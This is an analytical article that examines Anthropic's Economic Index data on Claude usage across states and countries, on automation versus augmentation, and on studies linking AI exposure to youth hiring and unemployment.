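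The simple regressions exaggerate convergence because each state's index contains noise. Suppose two states have a true index of 1, but by chance the August sample puts one at 1.2 and the other at 0.8. The November sample will probably put both closer to 1. The states will then seem to have converged, although their true indexes haven't changed. If noise made up 23% of the variation among states in August, a simple regression would give a β of 0.77 even with no convergence.

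Random sampling alone probably can't produce that much noise. Even in a state with 100 conversations, chance would typically move the count by only about 10%, and the real differences between states are much larger. But a few heavy users or an exam week at a large university could have a bigger effect in a small state, as Wyoming's abusive traffic did.

To correct for this, Anthropic used two-stage least squares, which relies on a variable that predicts a state's use but is unrelated to the noise in the August sample. The variable here was how closely the state's jobs match the tasks people bring to Claude. In effect, the method compares how strongly this match predicted use in August and in November. A β of 0.89 means the link was 11% weaker in November.

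The corrected estimates are also less certain. Only the 0.89 estimate differs from 1 by a statistically significant amount, and only at the 10% level, a weaker standard than researchers normally use. The 0.86 estimate could be consistent with no convergence.

A deeper problem is that the model assumes every state will end up with the same use per person. Anthropic's own results give reason to doubt this, because the mix of jobs explains most of the differences between states, and that mix changes slowly. Washington, D.C. may always use Claude more than a state where more people drive trucks. If so, states could converge quickly for a while but stop well short of equality.

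In its March 2026 report, Anthropic found that convergence had continued but slowed, and now estimated it would take five to nine years. Five years had been the slowest estimate in January and was now the fastest. If Anthropic used the same 90% standard, the new range implies a β of roughly 0.89 to 0.94. Between August and February, the top five states' share of per-person use fell from 30% to 24%. That share would be about 10% if per-person use were equal everywhere, because the measure gives every state equal weight regardless of population. The slowdown would be expected if states are heading for different levels of use, but it could also mean that noise had inflated the first estimate of the speed.

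### Countries are not converging

Anthropic found no sign that the gap between low-use and high-use countries narrowed or widened from August to November. By February, use had become slightly more concentrated. The top 20 countries' share of per-person use had risen from 45% to 48%, again treating all countries as equally large.

Some of that rise may be seasonal. Coursework makes up a larger share of use in poorer countries, so the drop in coursework over the same three months would have reduced use most there, even if no one in those countries had given up Claude. Anthropic doesn't test this.

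The follow-up to Strauss's analysis measures growth instead of concentration. From August to November, the median country's index rose 26% in the richest group, 22% in the poorest and 14% in the middle. On these figures, the poorest countries weren't falling far behind, but three months is a short time, and a small country's index can fluctuate a lot.

### What Anthropic warned about

The Financial Times headlined its story on the January report "Rich countries' greater use of AI risks deepening inequality, Anthropic warns". Asia Business Daily's *AI Adoption Expansion Warned to Deepen Gap Between Rich and Poor Nations* relayed the story to Korean readers. The Hans India's *Anthropic Warns AI Boom Could Deepen Global Inequality* quoted Anthropic's finding of "no evidence" that poorer countries were catching up, but left out that richer countries weren't getting further ahead either.

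Anthropic wrote that its findings raise the question of whether AI will narrow or widen the gaps between countries. Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, went further, telling the Financial Times that "you could see a divergence in living standards" if the productivity gains appear in the places that adopt AI early. Appel and colleagues had made the same conditional argument in September, and Axios' *Anthropic data shows uneven AI adoption* (2025) reported it, including the condition.

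The condition matters because the January report doesn't estimate how Claude affects productivity, wages or output in any country outside the US. Strauss rightly makes this objection, since knowing that richer countries use Claude more doesn't show how much they gain from it. *Aggregate Gains from AI and Their Distribution* (Fan and Nguyen, 2026), an International Monetary Fund working paper, comes closer to measuring this gain by using five rounds of Index data to estimate how much labor cost AI saves. Its estimates still depend on where people use Claude rather than other AI products.

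Others have given similar warnings without using Claude's data. UNDP's *The Next Great Divergence* compares AI to industrialization, which left some countries far richer than others by 1900, though regional incomes had been almost equal a century earlier. The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* argues that weak electricity supply, skills, management and institutions limit what many countries can gain from AI.

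### Whether better prompts get better answers

Anthropic also argues that "expanding access alone will not suffice" and that poorer countries in particular need to develop people's ability to use AI well. People in countries with high use tend to work with Claude on a task, while people in countries with low use more often hand the task over. Appel and colleagues found this difference even after adjusting for the kinds of task. In countries where users write more sophisticated prompts, they also get more sophisticated answers. Anthropic measured both by the years of schooling a reader would need to understand them, and the averages had a correlation of 0.925 across 117 countries and 0.928 across 50 US states.

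African Tech Roundup's *After the launch party* draws a harsher conclusion from the same correlation. It calls AI "skill-locked" because people who can't write a sophisticated prompt can't get sophisticated value from it.

The correlation is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because it compares country averages, and averaging removes most of the differences between individual conversations. The averages can correlate strongly even if many people in each country get answers far above or below the level of their prompts.

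The June 2026 report partly answers this objection. Anthropic found a correlation of 0.87 across conversations, so the link isn't just a product of averaging. But much of the correlation could come from what people ask for. Requests for academic papers average more than 16 years of schooling and requests for recipes fewer than 10, and the answers differ in the same way. To find out whether wording matters, someone would have to give Claude the same request in plain and in sophisticated language and compare the answers.

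The gap of about a year between prompts and answers in June was widest where people described something for Claude to build:

| What Claude produced | Years of schooling, answer minus prompt |
|---|---|
| Images and graphics | +2.6 |
| Games | +1.9 |
| Apps and websites | +1.7 |
| Emails | +0.3 |
| Academic papers | 0.0 |
| Blog posts | −0.1 |

Anthropic suggests that some of the gap comes from tone, because people type short, informal requests and Claude replies in polished prose. Still, a person who asks for a website in simple words seems to get something more advanced than the request. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that the user's skill determines how advanced AI's output is.

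A higher reading level also doesn't necessarily make a reply more useful, though Anthropic's measure counts it as more sophisticated. If a farmer asks in plain words why her maize is turning yellow, a plain answer is probably better than one that takes 16 years of schooling to understand.

Task success would be better evidence, but Claude succeeded less often in countries with more sophisticated prompts. Anthropic suggests that educated users may attempt more difficult tasks, which is plausible. Among US states the relationship was positive, but it was no longer statistically significant after Anthropic controlled for income, the purpose of the conversations and other differences. Neither result shows that people in better-educated places get more out of each conversation. The higher success of experienced users better supports the view that skill matters, though those users may differ from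 newer ones in other ways.

It also isn't clear that working with Claude is more valuable than handing it a task. Respondents to Anthropic's June survey estimated what share of their work AI could do alone, and the estimates were about 10 percentage points lower in high-income countries than elsewhere. Users in poorer countries might therefore save more time on their work, or face more competition from AI for it. The respondents were regular Claude users, who are probably quite unlike most workers in a poor country.

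### How Microsoft's map differs

A country can have a low index because people there use something else, such as ChatGPT or a local chatbot. Microsoft's figures avoid this problem because they cover generative AI products generally. The company uses anonymized data from devices that run its software to estimate the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used such a product in a given period. It then adjusts for the devices it can't see and for how many people have internet access. Misra, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe the method, which covers 147 economies, in *Measuring AI Diffusion*. They also find a strong correlation with GDP. Our World in Data warns in *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) that the estimates are less certain for Russia, Iran and parts of China.

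For the second half of 2025, Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) gives a world average of 16.3%. Dividing each country's share by that average makes it roughly comparable with Claude's index. The Claude figures here are from August, except Denmark's, which is from the January report:

| Country | Claude index | Share using any AI | Share divided by world average |
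|---|---|---|---|
| Israel | 7.0 | 36.1% | 2.2 |
| Singapore | 4.6 | 60.9% | 3.7 |
| Australia | 4.1 | 36.9% | 2.3 |
| New Zealand | 4.1 | 40.5% | 2.5 |
| South Korea | 3.7 | 30.7% | 1.9 |
| Denmark | 2.1 | 28.7% | 1.8 |

All six countries are above average on both measures, but each scores higher on Claude's index than on Microsoft's, and Israel drops from first on Claude's to fourth on Microsoft's. Microsoft measures the share of adults who use AI, so even if every adult in Israel used it, the country would score only about 6. Claude's index can reach 7 because it counts conversations, and Israel may have many programmers who use Claude all day. Claude's map therefore probably exaggerates how unequally people around the world use AI.

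The US has by far the most Claude use, but in the second quarter of 2026 it ranked only 21st on Microsoft's measure, with 33.0% of working-age people using AI, according to IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026). The United Arab Emirates ranked first with 73.3%, according to the Thai news agency InfoQuest (2026).

In January 2026, the same month as Anthropic's report, Microsoft (2026) described a "widening divide" between the Global North and the Global South, roughly the world's richer and poorer countries. Its later figures continue the series:

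| Period | North | South | Gap in points | North divided by South |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

The gap has widened by nearly three percentage points, but the ratio has barely moved because use grew by about a quarter in both groups. The ratio is the fairer comparison because Anthropic's Gini coefficient and top-20 share are also relative measures. It suggests that use in the South is growing at about the same rate but not catching up, much as Anthropic found for Claude in January.

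Microsoft's data also suggest that access matters more than Anthropic's conclusion might imply. About 90% of people in the North have internet access, compared with 66% in the South. Among people who are online, AI use in early 2026 works out to about 31% in the North and 23% in the South, which lowers the North-to-South ratio from 1.79 to 1.3. Getting more people online might not close the gap by that much, since people still offline are probably poorer and less educated than those already online. Microsoft also uses internet access to calculate its estimates of AI use, so some of the relationship between the two comes from its method.

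Language is another barrier. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* finds lower use in countries such as Malawi and Laos, whose main languages have little text for AI models to learn from, even after adjusting for income and internet access. Better models can lower that barrier quickly. In South Korea, the share of people using AI rose from 30.7% in the second half of 2025 to 40.6% in the second quarter of 2026. Microsoft links a surge in ChatGPT use there to GPT-5's much better Korean. Growth in Korean incomes could not explain an increase of about a third in well under a year.

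## Working with Claude or handing work over: the figures and the reactions

People in countries with little Claude use hand over whole tasks more often than people elsewhere, but the balance between handing work over and working together has also shifted over time. Since its first report, Anthropic has sorted conversations into five types:

- Directive: the user gives Claude a task, such as translating a document, and Claude completes it with little back-and-forth.
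- Feedback loop: the user hands over a task and gives Claude feedback as needed.
- Task iteration: the user and Claude work on something together over several rounds.
- Learning: the user asks for information or an explanation.
- Validation: the user asks Claude for feedback on their own work.

Directive conversations and feedback loops count as automation, and the other three types count as augmentation. About 3% of conversations fit none of the five.

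A small change in a chat can move it from automation to augmentation. In Anthropic's example, a user asks Claude to edit an email and then to make it more casual, which is a feedback loop and so counts as automation. If the user had also suggested a new opening, Claude might have labeled the chat task iteration, which counts as augmentation. Learning, another type of augmentation, is very broad. It presumably includes a question about last night's football score, even though the user isn't doing any work.

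### The shift toward automation and back

On Claude.ai, the balance changed as follows. The figures for feedback loops are what remains of automation after subtracting directive use.

| | January 2025 | August 2025 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Augmentation | 56% | 47% | 52% |
| Automation | 41% | 49% | 45% |
| Directive use | 27% | 39% | 32% |
| Feedback loops | 14% | 10% | 13% |

In March 2025, augmentation still led automation by 55% to 42%. By February 2026, augmentation's share had risen to 53%, slightly above its November level, according to the marketing news site PPC Land.

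Anthropic first thought the August figures might reflect better models and users who had grown more familiar with them. When augmentation regained its lead in November, Anthropic suggested that new features "may have shifted usage patterns" toward collaboration. These features let Claude create files, remember earlier conversations and use Skills, which let users customize it for their workflows.

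This is a conjecture, and the same features could just as well encourage people to hand tasks over. Someone who can get a finished spreadsheet from one request has less reason to build it with Claude step by step, and people have less to explain to a chatbot that remembers earlier conversations. Anthropic could test the idea by comparing people who used the new features with people who didn't.

Another possible cause is the change of classifier, from Claude Sonnet 4 for the August conversations to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for the November ones. A different label on only one conversation in twenty could produce a five-point rise in augmentation. Running both models on the same conversations would show how much of the rise came from the change of classifier.

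Changes in what people asked about probably explain less of the rise in augmentation. The rise occurred across occupational groups and came mainly from task iteration, not learning, so students returning to school can't be the main cause. Some programmers may have moved their most automated work to Claude Code, but computing's share of conversations fell by only two points. Even if all of those lost conversations had been automated, losing them would have raised augmentation only from 47% to 48%.

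Anthropic still sees an underlying trend toward automation, because automation's share was four points higher in November than in January. That is weak evidence, given the change of classifier and the further rise in augmentation in February. Anthropic had also expected experienced users to delegate more, but its March 2026 report found the opposite.

People may have handed more tasks to Claude even though the automated share of Claude.ai conversations fell from 49% to 45% between August and November. If total use grew by more than about 9% in that time, the number of automated conversations rose. The samples can't show whether use grew that much, because Anthropic draws a million conversations each time, however many there were.

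### How the press read the November figures

Many early reports presented the figures as reassuring. Axios's *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026) reported that AI was mostly helping people do their jobs rather than putting them out of work. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Says Most Gen AI Use Still Involves Human Oversight* called AI "hardly the job replacer some feared". Slator's *New Anthropic Economic Index Translation Data 2026* found that conversations about translators' tasks made up 0.71% of use and mostly involved review, validation and support.

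On this reading, AI changes jobs more than it removes them, because people still decide what they want and improve the result. The June 2026 report offers some support for this. When Anthropic grouped work conversations by the pay of the matching occupations, users in the top third took 1.53 times as many turns as those in the bottom third, and Claude produced 1.34 times as much output per turn. In tasks that tend to pay well, then, Claude did more work and users were also more involved.

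But the 52% figure doesn't measure human oversight. It includes people who only wanted a fact explained and leaves out people who handed over a task and checked the result carefully after the chat. It also covers personal conversations and coursework, which made up more than half the sample. Slator's figures have a similar weakness, since a conversation about a translator's task may come from a customer who would otherwise have hired a translator.

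API use, which the chat data leave out, supports a less reassuring reading. About three-quarters of API records in November were automated, and businesses are more likely than individual chat users to build Claude into a process that once needed staff. PYMNTS mentioned this automated traffic but argued that it was concentrated in a limited set of tasks and didn't cover whole processes.

Augmentation can also reduce the need for workers. In *Worried about AI taking your job?* (Goldman, 2026), Anthropic's Peter McCrory says he delegates tasks to Claude that he "might have otherwise given to a research assistant if I had one". McCrory had no assistant to replace, and he may well have worked closely with Claude on those tasks, but an economist who can get this help from Claude has less reason to hire an assistant.

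McCrory treated the question as open. He told Goldman that effects would differ between occupations, that skill at delegating might become more important, and that "we don't know what's on the horizon".

### Amodei's forecast

Eleven days after the report, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *The Adolescence of Technology*, a far more worrying account of AI and work. He calls AI a "general labor substitute for humans" and repeats his 2025 prediction that it could displace half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. On the day the report came out, Axios' *AI+* newsletter (2026) had already reported its findings alongside this forecast and his warning of 10% to 20% unemployment.

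The essay and the report don't directly contradict each other. Amodei agrees that AI was probably not displacing jobs when he wrote, and his prediction is about later models. He also expects people and machines to work together for a period before machines take over the work.

His example is farming. When machines do 90% of a job, workers can spend all their time on the other 10% and produce ten times as much. Their wages may rise, and their numbers might too. Employment falls steeply only when machines can do nearly everything. On this account, one would expect a high share of augmentation midway through the process, so it can't show whether the steep fall in employment will follow.

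Farm workers could move to factories, and Amodei gives several reasons why office workers may find it harder to move:

- AI is improving much faster than earlier technologies did, which leaves people less time to adapt.
- It covers a wide range of mental work. A graduate who can't find an entry-level job in finance may find that AI has also reduced the openings in consulting and law.
- It seems to advance from weaker to stronger performance across many tasks, so it could displace people with lower general ability, who can't easily solve the problem by retraining.
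- Developers can train the next model on the tasks that the current one does badly, so the gaps that keep people employed may not last.

The last reason matters most for interpreting augmentation. The label "task iteration" covers both people who go back and forth with Claude because it makes mistakes and people who do so because they haven't yet decided what they want. Better models could turn many of the first group's conversations into directive ones, but may change little for the second group.

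Amodei accepts that large companies will be slow to adopt AI, but thinks this only delays the effects, partly because startups that need fewer workers could replace those companies. Others object that even if AI is better at everything, people can still gain from trade by specializing in what they do relatively well, a principle called comparative advantage. Amodei replies that human wages might then be very low, and that if AI were thousands of times more productive, dealing with people might not be worth even a small cost. His argument about very powerful AI is coherent, but it can't be tested with the November data because Claude Sonnet 4.5 was far less capable than that.

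Amodei's first proposal is to collect accurate, up-to-date data on job displacement. He cites the Economic Index as an example, including its data on whether people automate a task or collaborate with Claude on it. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, found Amodei's essay more valuable for such remedies than for its warnings.

Amodei has since given more weight to forces that could protect jobs. Fortune (2026) reported in May that he had cited the Jevons paradox, in which greater efficiency increases demand, and Amdahl's law, in which the slowest part of a system limits its speed. In the essay, he had already used the Jevons paradox to explain why farm wages once rose, but bet "pretty strongly" against AI following the same course. In July, Fortune (2026) contrasted his warnings with an essay in which McCrory argued that AI had caused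 no material rise in US unemployment. That counts against the early end of Amodei's forecast, which he first made in May 2025, but its five-year limit runs until 2030.

### The same conversation, different hiring decisions

Claude's label describes how a user and Claude divided the work in one conversation. Whether a job disappears depends on what the employer does with the time saved, and the transcript rarely contains that decision.

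Suppose five bookkeepers at a firm serve 100 clients, and working with Claude lets each handle 25 clients instead of 20. The firm then needs only four bookkeepers, or six if it lowers its prices and attracts 50 more clients. The conversations could be identical in both cases, and Claude could label them all augmentation. The firm would need the same number of bookkeepers in each case if they instead saved the time by handing whole tasks to Claude.

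Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude. The interviewees described few layoffs but reduced hiring. According to Neely's *AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan* (2026), two-thirds of the companies were hiring less because of AI, while only two described someone losing their job because the company had eliminated it. Most of the reductions came from companies that expected to grow without adding the staff they would otherwise have needed, and about a third came from not replacing people who resigned.

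Two of Neely's examples show why the split between automation and augmentation is a poor guide to hiring. One company cut the number of reviewers it planned to hire by more than 90% after an AI agent began checking documents against its approval rules, which is automation. Another decided it could do without junior analysts because executives could now query its databases themselves with AI. Refining a query with Claude over several rounds would count as augmentation, but the company still has fewer openings for analysts.

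The interviews can't show how common such decisions are because, as Faisal (2026) notes in *AI Isn't Firing People Yet*, Anthropic chose the companies for variety and not to represent the economy. All of them were also Anthropic's customers, so they had presumably found AI useful. Faisal also reports that contractors, especially those abroad, felt the cuts first, so counting only layoffs among a company's US employees would miss some losses.

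Anthropic's own workforce has changed in a similar direction. Wilmers and colleagues found that output per person rose as employees adopted AI agents, while junior positions made up a smaller share of technical hiring. The number of junior hires could still have risen if the company was hiring more people overall. People also remained heavily involved. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Hiring managers increasingly looked for judgment and autonomy over technical knowledge, which probably favors experienced applicants.

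### What Claude users expect for their own jobs

The user survey in Anthropic's June 2026 report also asked people how they expected AI to affect their work. Anthropic launched the survey in April, invited a random sample of Claude users and looked at up to 20 sessions per person from mid-May to early June. It excluded anyone with fewer than five sessions, which left roughly 9,700 people, only 12% of them women.

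Respondents chose one of five bands, from "almost none" to "nearly all", for the share of their work tasks that AI could already do entirely on its own. They then chose a band for the following year. Nearly six in ten chose a higher one, and over a third expected AI to be able to do most or nearly all of their tasks by then.

People's estimates of what AI could do now were higher in occupations where Anthropic's other measures showed more exposure. But the increase they expected was about the same across occupations, so software engineers and construction managers predicted similar progress in their own fields. Anthropic interprets this as a "rising tide" of AI ability. It could also mean that respondents shared a general impression of AI progress and applied it to their own jobs.

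Early-career workers gave the highest estimates of how much AI could do, roughly 10 percentage points above those of people with at least 15 years of experience, and they worried most about losing their jobs. Experienced workers more often mentioned building trust and managing people as things AI couldn't do. They may be right about their own work, but they may also find it easier to see the difficulty of a job they know well.

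Respondents were more worried about junior colleagues' jobs than about their own. About 10% thought they were likely or very likely to lose their own job within a year, slightly below the rate at which US workers normally lose jobs. Of that group, 38% attributed the risk to AI, or about 4% of all respondents. But more than a third of respondents put the chance of a junior colleague losing their job above 60%. The company interviews suggest that employers could instead end up with fewer junior workers by not hiring them.

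The people who delegated most to Claude expected AI to take on more of their tasks, but they were also more likely to expect it to improve their pay, job security and chances of finding a new job, as well as the meaning, autonomy and human contact in their work. The differences were largest for pay and finding a job. They were also more likely to think that AI had made their skills more valuable, and they reported learning from it as often as everyone else.

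Anthropic acknowledges that enthusiasm for AI could explain both the delegation and the optimism. The results hardly changed when it controlled for how long people had used Claude, but length of use is only a rough proxy for enthusiasm. A person's position at work could matter too. A business owner who hands a task to Claude keeps the time or money saved, while an employee who does the same may worry that the employer will need fewer staff. Anthropic also points out that people can lose skills without noticing, so those who report learning may still be losing skills.

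Even honest answers from active users would give a one-sided picture of AI's effect on jobs. Suppose a translation agency lets seven of its ten translators go and keeps three who use Claude every day. The survey could find the three, productive and optimistic, and none of the other seven. Some of those seven might still use Claude, perhaps to apply for jobs, but those who stopped would fall outside the sample. So would a graduate the agency never hired, unless she used Claude regularly.

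People can also lose work to Claude without ever using it. In the survey, 27% of respondents said AI saved them money on services they would otherwise have had to buy. The survey records this as a gain for the customer but doesn't measure the effect on the designer or accountant who would have done the work.

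## Whether usage data predict changes in employment

In the January report, Anthropic says that the strongest validation of its measures would be showing that they explain labor market outcomes. Payroll records and government surveys can be used to test this because, unlike Anthropic's user survey, they cover workers whether or not they use Claude. Economists who matched such records to Claude's usage data have found signs of slower hiring of young people but no clear rise in unemployment.

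### Young workers in payroll records

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used records from ADP, the largest payroll company in the US. Their sample had 3.5 to 5 million people a month, all full-time workers with known job titles at firms that had records for every month from January 2021 to September 2025. They sorted occupations into five groups by exposure to AI.

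Their main measure of exposure comes from ratings by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, not from Claude data. Eloundou and colleagues scored a task 1 if a language model alone could at least halve the time it takes, 0.5 if the model would need extra software to do so, and 0 otherwise.

Between late 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and September 2025, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by 6% in the two most exposed groups of occupations, while employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the same occupations grew by more than 8%. Among software developers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by nearly 20% from its peak.

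The paper's best-known figure, a 16% decline, comes from a comparison within firms. The regression controls for anything that affected a firm's whole young workforce in a given month, such as a lost contract or higher interest rates, and then compares the most exposed jobs with the least exposed. Suppose a firm has 100 young workers in each kind of job, and the least exposed group grows to 110. A 16% relative decline would mean the most exposed group shrinks to about 92. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also give the estimate as 15 log points, which is closer to 14%. The estimates for older workers were much smaller and not statistically significant, and salary trends hardly differed between more and less exposed jobs.

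To see what kind of AI use goes with the decline, Brynjolfsson and colleagues sorted occupations by their shares of automation and augmentation in the Claude usage data from the first Economic Index report. Employment of young workers fell in the occupations with the most automation, but in those with the most augmentation it grew about as fast as in any other group.

The label on a single conversation is weak evidence of an employer's plans, but averages over a whole occupation may be more informative. This result is weaker than the 16% decline because it compares raw trends without controlling for what happened at each firm. The conversations also date from around the start of 2025, about two years after the decline began, so Claude's data help explain a change that had already happened, which is easier than predicting one.

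The decline remained when Brynjolfsson and colleagues left out computer occupations and technology firms, so it isn't just a slump in tech hiring after the pandemic. It also appeared in jobs that people can't do from home, such as bank teller. One check favors usage data over Eloundou's ratings. When exposure was measured by the ratings, employment in the most exposed group grew more slowly than in the others from around 2020, before generative AI could have been the cause. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Claude usage data instead, the most exposed group kept pace with the others until generative AI arrived, then fell behind.

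### Observed exposure and unemployment

Two Anthropic economists, Massenkoff and McCrory (2026), ran a second test in March 2026. In *Labor market impacts of AI*, they built a measure called observed exposure from Eloundou's ratings and Claude's usage in August and November 2025. A task counts if a language model could in theory speed it up and people use Claude for it enough at work. Automated use gets full weight and augmentation gets half. The measure averages the tasks, weighted by the share of working time each takes. Unlike observed exposure, effective AI coverage discounts each task by Claude's success rate.

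Suppose a worker spends 50% of her time on a task that people fully automate with Claude, 20% on a task where people only work alongside Claude, and 30% on tasks that don't appear in the data. Her occupation's observed exposure is 50% plus half of 20%, or 60%.

Computer programmers have the highest observed exposure, at 75%, and data entry keyers are at 67%. About 30% of US workers, including cooks and lifeguards, have an exposure of zero. Actual use is far below what the ratings suggest is possible. In computer and mathematical occupations, a language model could help with 94% of tasks according to the ratings, but observed exposure is only 33%.

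Massenkoff and McCrory then used the Current Population Survey, the household survey behind the US unemployment rate, to compare the most exposed quarter of workers with the 30% who have no exposure. The gap in unemployment between these groups has hardly changed since ChatGPT's release. The slight increase for exposed workers was statistically indistinguishable from zero. They also found no clear increase when they moved the cutoff anywhere from the top half to the top 5%, or when they used unemployment insurance claims.

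This rules out a large shock but not a small one. Massenkoff and McCrory estimate that they could detect a difference of about one percentage point. Unemployment in the exposed group is around 3%, so they would notice if it doubled, as the national rate did in the Great Recession. They could miss a rise of half a point, which would add only about an eighth of a point to national unemployment because the group is about a quarter of the workforce.

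The test can also miss people who never got hired, because the survey sorts unemployed people by their previous job and graduates looking for a first job don't have one. Massenkoff and McCrory therefore measured how often people aged 22 to 25 started new jobs. About 2% a month started jobs in unexposed occupations, and that rate held steady. Since ChatGPT's release, the rate for the most exposed occupations has averaged 14% below its 2022 level, relative to the unexposed ones. Workers over 25 showed no such drop.

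That 14% is only just statistically significant, and young people who didn't start an exposed job may have stayed where they were, taken other work or gone back to school. TechInformed reports that Anthropic corrected the first version of the chart three days after publication because the labels of the two groups were swapped.

The 14% is a drop in the rate of new hires, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues' 16% is a drop in the number of people employed. The two figures are consistent, because if firms hire 14% fewer young people for a long time and people leave at the same rate as before, the number employed will eventually settle 14% lower too.

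Massenkoff and McCrory also compared observed exposure with the US government's employment projections for 2024 to 2034. For every additional 10 points of exposure, projected growth was 0.6 percentage points lower, while Eloundou's ratings alone showed no link. This is weak support because the projections are themselves forecasts. Massenkoff and McCrory note that past projections added little to a simple extrapolation of existing trends.

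### Changing the platform changes the estimate

Massenkoff and McCrory tried many versions of their measure, for example with a different weight for automation, and the ranking of occupations barely changed. But every version used Claude usage data. Yin and Ogut's *Who Uses AI?* (2026) tested the effect of taking usage data from elsewhere.

They object that usage logs mix what AI can do in an occupation with how many people from that occupation use the platform. Computer and mathematical occupations account for 3.4% of US jobs but 32% of Claude.ai conversations in February 2026. Food preparation accounts for 8.8% of jobs and 0.7% of conversations. A low score for cooks could mean that AI is little help to them or that few cooks use Claude.

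To see how much this matters, Yin and Ogut took 13.1 million observations from the American Community Survey, a large government survey, for 2015 to 2024. They estimated how employment changed after 2022 in more exposed occupations, then ran the same regression again with other exposure data. The estimates below are for an occupation one standard deviation more exposed than average:

| Exposure data | Change in employment, percentage points |
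|---|---|
| Claude.ai, first report | −0.12 |
| Claude.ai, February 2026 | −0.22 |
| API, February 2026 | −0.15 |
| Microsoft Copilot | −0.19 |
| Observed exposure | −0.14 |
| Microsoft Copilot, reweighted to the workforce | −0.11 |
| Observed exposure, reweighted to the workforce | −0.01 |

Before reweighting, the largest estimate is 1.9 times the smallest, and both come from Claude.ai data. A researcher who used the newest release would find an effect almost twice as large as with the first release, even though nothing about the workers has changed.

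All of the unadjusted estimates are negative, and the differences between them fell just short of statistical significance. The evidence that the estimates differ was stronger for wages and labor force participation.

Yin and Ogut also rebuild observed exposure separately from Claude.ai and API data. The Claude.ai versions give estimates between −0.08 and −0.10, and the API versions between +0.02 and +0.06. None of the API estimates is statistically significant, so they are compatible with no effect or a small negative one. The signs differ only with this rebuilt measure. When Yin and Ogut use the API's share of conversations directly, the estimate is negative and significant, much like Claude.ai's.

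They attribute the difference in signs to differences between the channels' users, since both channels share the same models and sorting method. But one piece of work can also add many records to the API data and only one to the Claude.ai data, which would change the mix of occupations even if the same people used both.

### Reweighting two occupations

Yin and Ogut try to remove the effect of who uses the platform by dividing each occupation's score by its overrepresentation. An invented economy with two occupations shows how this works:

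| | Programmers | Office clerks |
|---|---|---|
| Share of workers | 20% | 80% |
| Share of conversations | 60% | 40% |
| Overrepresentation | 3 | 0.5 |
| True exposure | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Score from the logs | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| Score after reweighting | 0.6 | 0.4 |

AI can do 1.5 times as much of a programmer's job as of a clerk's. But relative to their numbers in the workforce, programmers have three times as many conversations as expected and clerks have half as many, so programmers appear nine times as exposed as clerks in the logs. Dividing the programmers' figure by 3 and the clerks' by 0.5 restores the true ratio of 1.5.

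With the real data, this correction shrinks the estimate for observed exposure by 93%, from −0.139 to −0.010, which is no longer distinguishable from zero. The Copilot estimate shrinks by 42% and remains significant. Yin and Ogut expected the Copilot estimate to shrink less because Copilot's mix of occupations is closer to the workforce's.

The correction adjusts for how many conversations come from each occupation, but not for which tasks they cover. Suppose clerks spend half their time on emails, where AI could do 80% of the work, and half on filing paper, where it could do none. Their true exposure is 0.4. If they ask Claude only about emails, their score after reweighting is 0.8, which is twice their true exposure and higher than the programmers' 0.6.

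Yin and Ogut therefore argue that the true effect lies between the original and reweighted estimates, a fall of 0.01 to 0.14 percentage points. The argument assumes that the choice of tasks within occupations biases the estimate in the same direction as the mix of occupations does. They find this plausible, since early adopters probably favor the most rewarding uses in both cases, but they acknowledge that nobody can check it with the data that platforms publish. Checking it would require a survey of how a representative group of workers spends its time, using the same list of tasks.

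Some evidence suggests that the tasks in chat logs are unrepresentative. Yin and Ogut cite a 2026 study by Alexander Bick and colleagues, who found that more than 15% of ChatGPT conversations match the task of editing written materials, though only 1.6% of workers are in occupations that include it. In their survey of workers, the most common 5% of tasks made up 19% of AI use, compared with 57% in chat data.

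The 93% may also be too large because the correction assumes that an occupation's observed exposure score rises with its share of conversations. As Massenkoff and McCrory describe their measure, a task counts once it has enough use, and further conversations don't raise the score. If programmers in the example already scored 0.6 and clerks 0.4, dividing by 3 and by 0.5 would give 0.2 and 0.8, and clerks would wrongly look four times as exposed as programmers. Something like this may have happened in the reweighting, which ranks cashiers among the most exposed occupations and moves statistical assistants down 340 places.

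Observed exposure still depends partly on how popular Claude is in an occupation, because a programmer's rare tasks reach the threshold more easily than a cook's rare tasks do. Yin and Ogut are right that the measure partly reflects Claude's customers, but dividing by overrepresentation probably removes some real exposure too. The reweighted estimate also has a margin of error of about 0.09 points either way, so the decline could still be about two-thirds as large as originally estimated.

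The link between AI exposure and lower government projections of employment growth also depends on the method. Reweighting cuts it by 45%. It reverses when exposure is measured by a survey of how many workers in each occupation use AI, so that more exposed occupations have higher projected growth.

Yin and Ogut's objection doesn't apply to the 16% decline among young workers, because that figure is based on Eloundou's ratings rather than platform data. It does apply to the finding that the decline is concentrated where Claude use is automated, since users of other platforms might automate different work. Their results for workers under 25 add to the doubt, because the estimate was positive with observed exposure and negative with Copilot data.

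Their own regressions use employment data that end in 2024, before most companies had AI agents. For six of the ten exposure measures they tried, employment trends in more and less exposed occupations already differed before 2022, which makes it harder to attribute later differences to AI. The regressions are a good test of how much the choice of data matters, but they provide little evidence of how many jobs AI has affected.

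### Junior hiring at Anthropic

Anthropic's study of its own workforce avoids the problem of unrepresentative users, because the company can see both how its employees use Claude and whom it hires. Wilmers and colleagues suggest that Anthropic "could be a leading indicator" for the rest of the economy.

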